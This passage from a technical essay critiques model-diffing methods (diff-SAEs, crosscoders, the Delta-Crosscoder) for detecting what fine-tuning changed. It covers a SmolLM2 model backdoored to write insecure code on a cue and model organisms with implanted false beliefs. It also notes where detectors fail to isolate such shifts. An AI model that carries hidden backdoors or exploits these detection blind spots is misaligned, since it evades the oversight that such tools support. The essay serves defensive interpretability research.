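Kumar's experiment is closer to the case of a short shift. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write insecure code when the context contains one cue and safe code when it contains another. At layer 18, the difference between the original and fine-tuned models was 0.93 percent of the activation variance after LoRA training and 1.44 percent after training all the weights. Taking square roots gives a typical shift of about 10 to 12 percent of $\sqrt{V}$. This shift includes everything that fine-tuning changed, so the part specific to the backdoor may be shorter.

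Kumar scored every latent by how well its firing separated samples with the cue from samples without it, and reported the best latent in each dictionary. The backdoor isolation score is

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F)$$

where $P$ (precision) is the share of the latent's active samples that contain the cue, $R$ (recall) is the share of cue samples on which it is active, and $F$ is the false positive rate. At layer 18, the diff-SAEs scored 0.40 after both kinds of fine-tuning, while the crosscoders scored 0.010 after LoRA and 0.000 after full fine-tuning.

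A score of 0.40 sounds modest, but it is the highest possible in this test. A latent counts as active only on the 5 percent of samples where its strength is highest. The test had 2,500 samples, so 125 could count as active, while 500 contained the cue. If all 125 are cue samples, precision is 1, recall is $125/500 = 0.25$, and the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1-0) = 0.40$$

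Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes the recall in this way. The diff-SAE latent's strongest 125 firings were all correct, but the score gives no information about the other 375 cue samples.

The ceiling also hides differences between dictionaries that reach it. Diff-SAEs with 3,840 and 30,720 latents both scored 0.40 at layer 18, which shows only that both sizes were sufficient to reach the maximum, though Kumar takes it as a sign that the backdoor lies along a coherent direction. If the two models differ most on samples with the cue, a much simpler measure, ranking samples by the length of $\delta$, would also give 0.40, but Kumar compared the diff-SAEs only with crosscoders.

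#### Did the crosscoder fail to isolate the backdoor, or fail to train?

The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent that fired at random on 5 percent of samples would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored well below this. With so many latents, chance should have produced some scores above 0.08, so most of the latents were probably inactive on these samples or had learned very little.

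Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens in batches of 256, which comes to fewer than 1,000 updates if each token appeared once. Kassem and colleagues used 800 times as many tokens for their crosscoders. Kumar's crosscoder also used an L1 penalty, which other researchers had already shown to cause artefacts. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap. All the results come from a single random seed.

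The results at deeper layers are also inconclusive. After full fine-tuning, the crosscoder's score rose to 0.235 at layer 26, where the difference was 5.05 percent of the activation variance. This is consistent with the shift being easier to represent when it makes up a larger share of the variance. But after LoRA training, the crosscoder scored only 0.016 at the same layer, even though the difference was 5.33 percent of the variance.

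The experiment is therefore good evidence that a diff-SAE can isolate a small shift even with little training, but weak evidence that a properly trained crosscoder would miss it.

### Adding the difference to a crosscoder

The Delta-Crosscoder is the closest test for the analyst with the cake model. Kassem and colleagues keep the crosscoder's two reconstructions, so the dictionary still describes what the models share, and add the loss on the difference. They also change several other parts of the training, each of which could independently help the dictionary capture a small shift.

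The Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80 percent of its dictionary for latents that the two models do not have to share. Shared latents cannot take those entries, so a latent for the shift can get one more easily. The two groups also have separate sparsity budgets, so a latent for the shift no longer has to outscore a shared latent to fire. The larger budget goes to the shared latents. The listed settings appear to allow 400 active shared latents and 200 others. If so, the Delta-Crosscoder could have up to 600 active latents, while the ordinary crosscoders in the comparison had 200 or 400 in total.

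Because the difference loss masks out the shared latents, small differences between their two decoder vectors cannot reduce it by absorbing the shift.

The training text changes too. The researchers drew 200,000 prompts from general sources, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and passed every prompt and response through both models. This "contrastive text" made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. If fine-tuning affects what a model writes on unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model's answers should contain more of the trained behavior than ordinary web pages do, which would raise the shift's firing frequency $p$. By default, the researchers also included the fine-tuning data.

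#### Ten organisms out of ten

The researchers compared the method with designated shared latents and with ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. They counted a model organism as recovered if steering with one of the latents changed the relevant behavior and the text that most strongly activated that latent matched the behavior. The table also gives each dictionary's FVE for the cake organism.

| Dictionary | Organisms recovered | Cake organism recovered? | FVE, cake organism |
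|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 | Yes | 72.65% |
| Designated shared latents | 6 of 10 | No | 72.65% |
| BatchTopK, $k = 200$ | 4 or 5 of 10 | No | 69.53% |
| BatchTopK, $k = 400$ | 4 of 10 | No | 77.73% |

The number of organisms that BatchTopK recovered with a $k$ of 200 is uncertain because the paper names five in the comparison but gives the total as four in the discussion.

On the cake organism, the Delta-Crosscoder and the crosscoder with designated shared latents had the same FVE, but only the Delta-Crosscoder had a latent that controlled the false baking advice. The dictionary with the highest FVE had no such latent. This is direct evidence that FVE barely depends on whether a dictionary has represented the shift.

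Kassem and colleagues say that the Delta-Crosscoder's FVE is typically within 1 to 2 percentage points of the other crosscoders', but some gaps in their results are larger. For the organism that learned to prefer cats, it was about 3 to 4 points lower. Even a 1-point gap is large compared with the effect of leaving out a 5 percent shift on every token, which would lower a dictionary's FVE by at most 0.25 points.

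The reported values are also too coarse to show such a small change. Each is a multiple of 1/256, cut to two decimal places. Values between 0.5 and 1 are spaced 1/256 apart in bfloat16, the low-precision format that the researchers list for training. If the FVE was calculated in this format, it moves in steps of 0.39 percentage points, so two dictionaries could have the same reported FVE even if one captured all of a 5 percent shift and the other captured none.

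The count of ten includes one weak case, the organism that learned to prefer cats. Steering on unrelated prompts had inconsistent effects, and steering the original model made it mention animals more often, including dogs and dolphins, rather than prefer cats. The latent fired on text about cats and on number sequences like those in the training data, so it seems connected to the fine-tuning, but steering with it affected behavior much less specifically than in the false-fact organisms.

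*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the total. It finds that how well interpretability methods work on an organism depends strongly on how its creators trained it. In organisms based on Gemma 3 1B with quirks about Italian food or military submarines, SAE comparisons had such a high noise floor that little usable signal remained. A method that recovers ten organisms might do much worse on ten others that have the same behaviors but were trained differently.

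#### Which change made the difference?

The improvement could come from the difference loss, the reserved latents, the separate budgets, the contrastive text or some combination. Telling these apart would require removing each one in turn, but the researchers varied only the fine-tuning data and the dictionary size. Removing the fine-tuning data did not noticeably weaken the results in the two settings they tried. A larger dictionary preserved the effect but split it among more latents.

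The researchers gave the difference loss a weight of only 0.005, which is a reason to doubt that it caused most of the improvement. As the rearrangement of the squares showed, the two ordinary reconstruction errors already include the error in the difference with a weight of 0.5. If both losses are on the same scale, the new term raises this weight to 0.505, an increase of 1 percent. Such a small change is unlikely to have raised the number of recovered organisms from six to ten.

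However, the two losses may not be on the same scale. Kassem and colleagues report that larger weights made the difference loss dominate training and worsened the reconstructions, which would be surprising if a weight of 0.005 added only 1 percent. For example, if their code averages the reconstruction loss over the dimensions of the activation but sums the difference loss, the same weight would have an effect thousands of times stronger. Their definition of the difference also allows the two activations to come from different texts. The difference would then be much longer than the fine-tuning shift, which would also make the difference loss larger.

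The other changes could explain much of the improvement without any change in weighting. Reserved latents and separate budgets relax the two tests that a short shift must pass. But designated shared latents already provide some protection against competition and recovered only six organisms, so reserving latents is probably not enough by itself. If the other crosscoders did not train on the contrastive text, the Delta-Crosscoder also had more examples of the shift to learn from.

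#### Misses, false positives and identical models

A method that searches for small differences might find some that do not matter. Kassem and colleagues report a "false positive" rate of 0 percent for the Delta-Crosscoder and 40 to 60 percent for the other methods, but they count a false positive whenever a method recovers no valid latent for an organism. That is usually called a miss, so these rates restate the recovery counts and do not measure how often a method finds differences that do not matter.

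A false positive is a latent that looks specific to fine-tuning but has no effect on the trained behavior. The researchers tested three latents per organism, and in most settings only the highest-ranked one affected that behavior, so up to two of every three candidates were false positives. This is manageable when an analyst tests only three latents, but a high rank alone doesn't show that a latent represents the fine-tuning.

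The researchers also trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For every non-shared latent, one copy's share of the decoder length was between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these latents passed the steering test. The method therefore did not produce a false difference when $\delta$ was exactly zero.

That test is easy to pass, because any real fine-tuning changes many activations, including some unrelated to the behavior being studied. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, show why a harder test is needed. They trained twelve crosscoders on identical models and found no latents that appeared specific to one copy. They then compared Qwen3 4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and found model-specific latents that were reproducible across random seeds. But removing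 these latents had no detectable task-specific effect compared with removing random latents of matched magnitude. A crosscoder can pass the identical-model test and still find latents that do not explain the trained behavior.

A better control for the cake organism would be a model with the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary text. Its activations would also shift, but it would not have learned anything false about baking.

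### A loss that moves between the two targets

An experiment that changed only the weight on the difference would test the explanation more cleanly. One of the researchers behind *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* proposed a suitable loss in the comments on the post, but said that they had not yet tried it:

$$L_\alpha = \lVert e\rVert^2 + \lVert e'\rVert^2 + 2\alpha\,e\cdot e', \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 0$$

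The comment uses $\lambda$ for the coefficient, written here as $\alpha$ to keep it apart from the sparsity penalty. When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the ordinary crosscoder loss. When $\alpha$ is $-1$, it becomes $\lVert e'-e\rVert^2$, the error in the difference alone. Rewriting it in terms of the sum and difference of the errors shows what happens in between:

$$L_\alpha = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\lVert e+e'\rVert^2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\lVert e'-e\rVert^2$$

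The table gives the weight on the difference divided by the weight on the sum, calculated from this formula.

| $\alpha$ | Relative weight on the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 3 |
| −0.9 | 19 |
| −0.99 | 199 |
| −1 | Only the difference counts |

Most of the useful range of $\alpha$ is close to $-1$. Suppose a crosscoder leaves 10 percent of $V$ unexplained in each model, with nearly identical errors, and misses a shift whose mean squared length is 1 percent of $V$. The error in the sum is then about 40 times as large as the error in the difference, and the two contribute equally to the loss only when $\alpha$ is about $-0.95$. Moving $\alpha$ from 0 to $-0.5$ would raise the shift's share of the loss only from about 2 percent to 7 percent. If the Delta-Crosscoder's two losses have the same scale, its weight of 0.005 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about $-0.005$, ignoring the mask.

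A researcher could train several crosscoders on the same text, with the same $D$ and $k$, and vary only $\alpha$. If crosscoders miss the shift mainly because it accounts for a small share of the loss, a latent for it should appear as $\alpha$ approaches $-1$. If none appears even at $-1$, but a diff-SAE finds one, the remaining obstacle is probably the encoder, which still has to detect the shift within two full activations.

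At $\alpha = -1$, the loss depends only on $d_i'-d_i$, so adding the same vector to both decoder vectors leaves it unchanged. The relative lengths of the decoder vectors, which normally separate shared from exclusive latents, would then no longer have a clear meaning, and the crosscoder would lose one of its main uses. A value slightly above $-1$ would avoid this and still give the difference most of the weight.

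### What difference training gives up

Subtracting activations requires two models that process the same tokens and whose activations have the same size and corresponding dimensions. A model and its fine-tuned version usually meet these conditions, but separately trained models such as Llama and Qwen do not. A crosscoder can still compare such models because it learns a separate decoder for each.

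A diff-SAE also does not describe the original model. Suppose a latent fires when the cake model's activations shift toward baking. The decoder vector gives the direction of the change, but an analyst cannot tell whether the original model already represented baking on that token or whether fine-tuning introduced it. The analyst would have to examine the original activations separately, perhaps with another dictionary. Crosscoders do not fully solve this problem either. Minder and colleagues note that their crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that fires in new contexts.

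The decoder bias can absorb any constant part of the shift. Because the diff-SAE still minimizes squared error, it favors large and frequent components of the varying part, just as an ordinary SAE does within $x$. It can therefore still miss a shift that is small and rare compared with the rest of the difference. As an illustration, suppose fine-tuning makes a large change to a model's writing style, so that $V_\delta$ is 4 percent of $V$, and also adds a hidden behavior whose shift has a $\rho$ of 0.01 on 1 percent of tokens. A latent for the hidden behavior would save 0.25 percent of $V_\delta$ each time it fires and 0.0025 percent over all of training. The earlier 5 percent shift could save the same percentages of $V$, and it fell short of the average bars for both the dictionary and the slots.

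Large components of $\delta$ can be unimportant, such as the very large shift on the first token. After training the diff-SAE, Aranguri and colleagues address this by ranking its latents by their estimated effect on the models' predictions. This helps only if the diff-SAE has a latent for the behavior and the analyst has text on which the behavior makes the two models' predictions differ.

Some of the difference may also be specific to one training run. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, the set of active SAE latents differed about as much between two reinforcement learning runs with different random seeds as it did before and after reinforcement learning. A diff-SAE trained on the original model and a single fine-tuned version cannot separate this variation from the effects of the training data, and would assign latents to whichever is larger. An analyst who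 can repeat the fine-tuning with another seed could check which latents also fire on the second model's shift.
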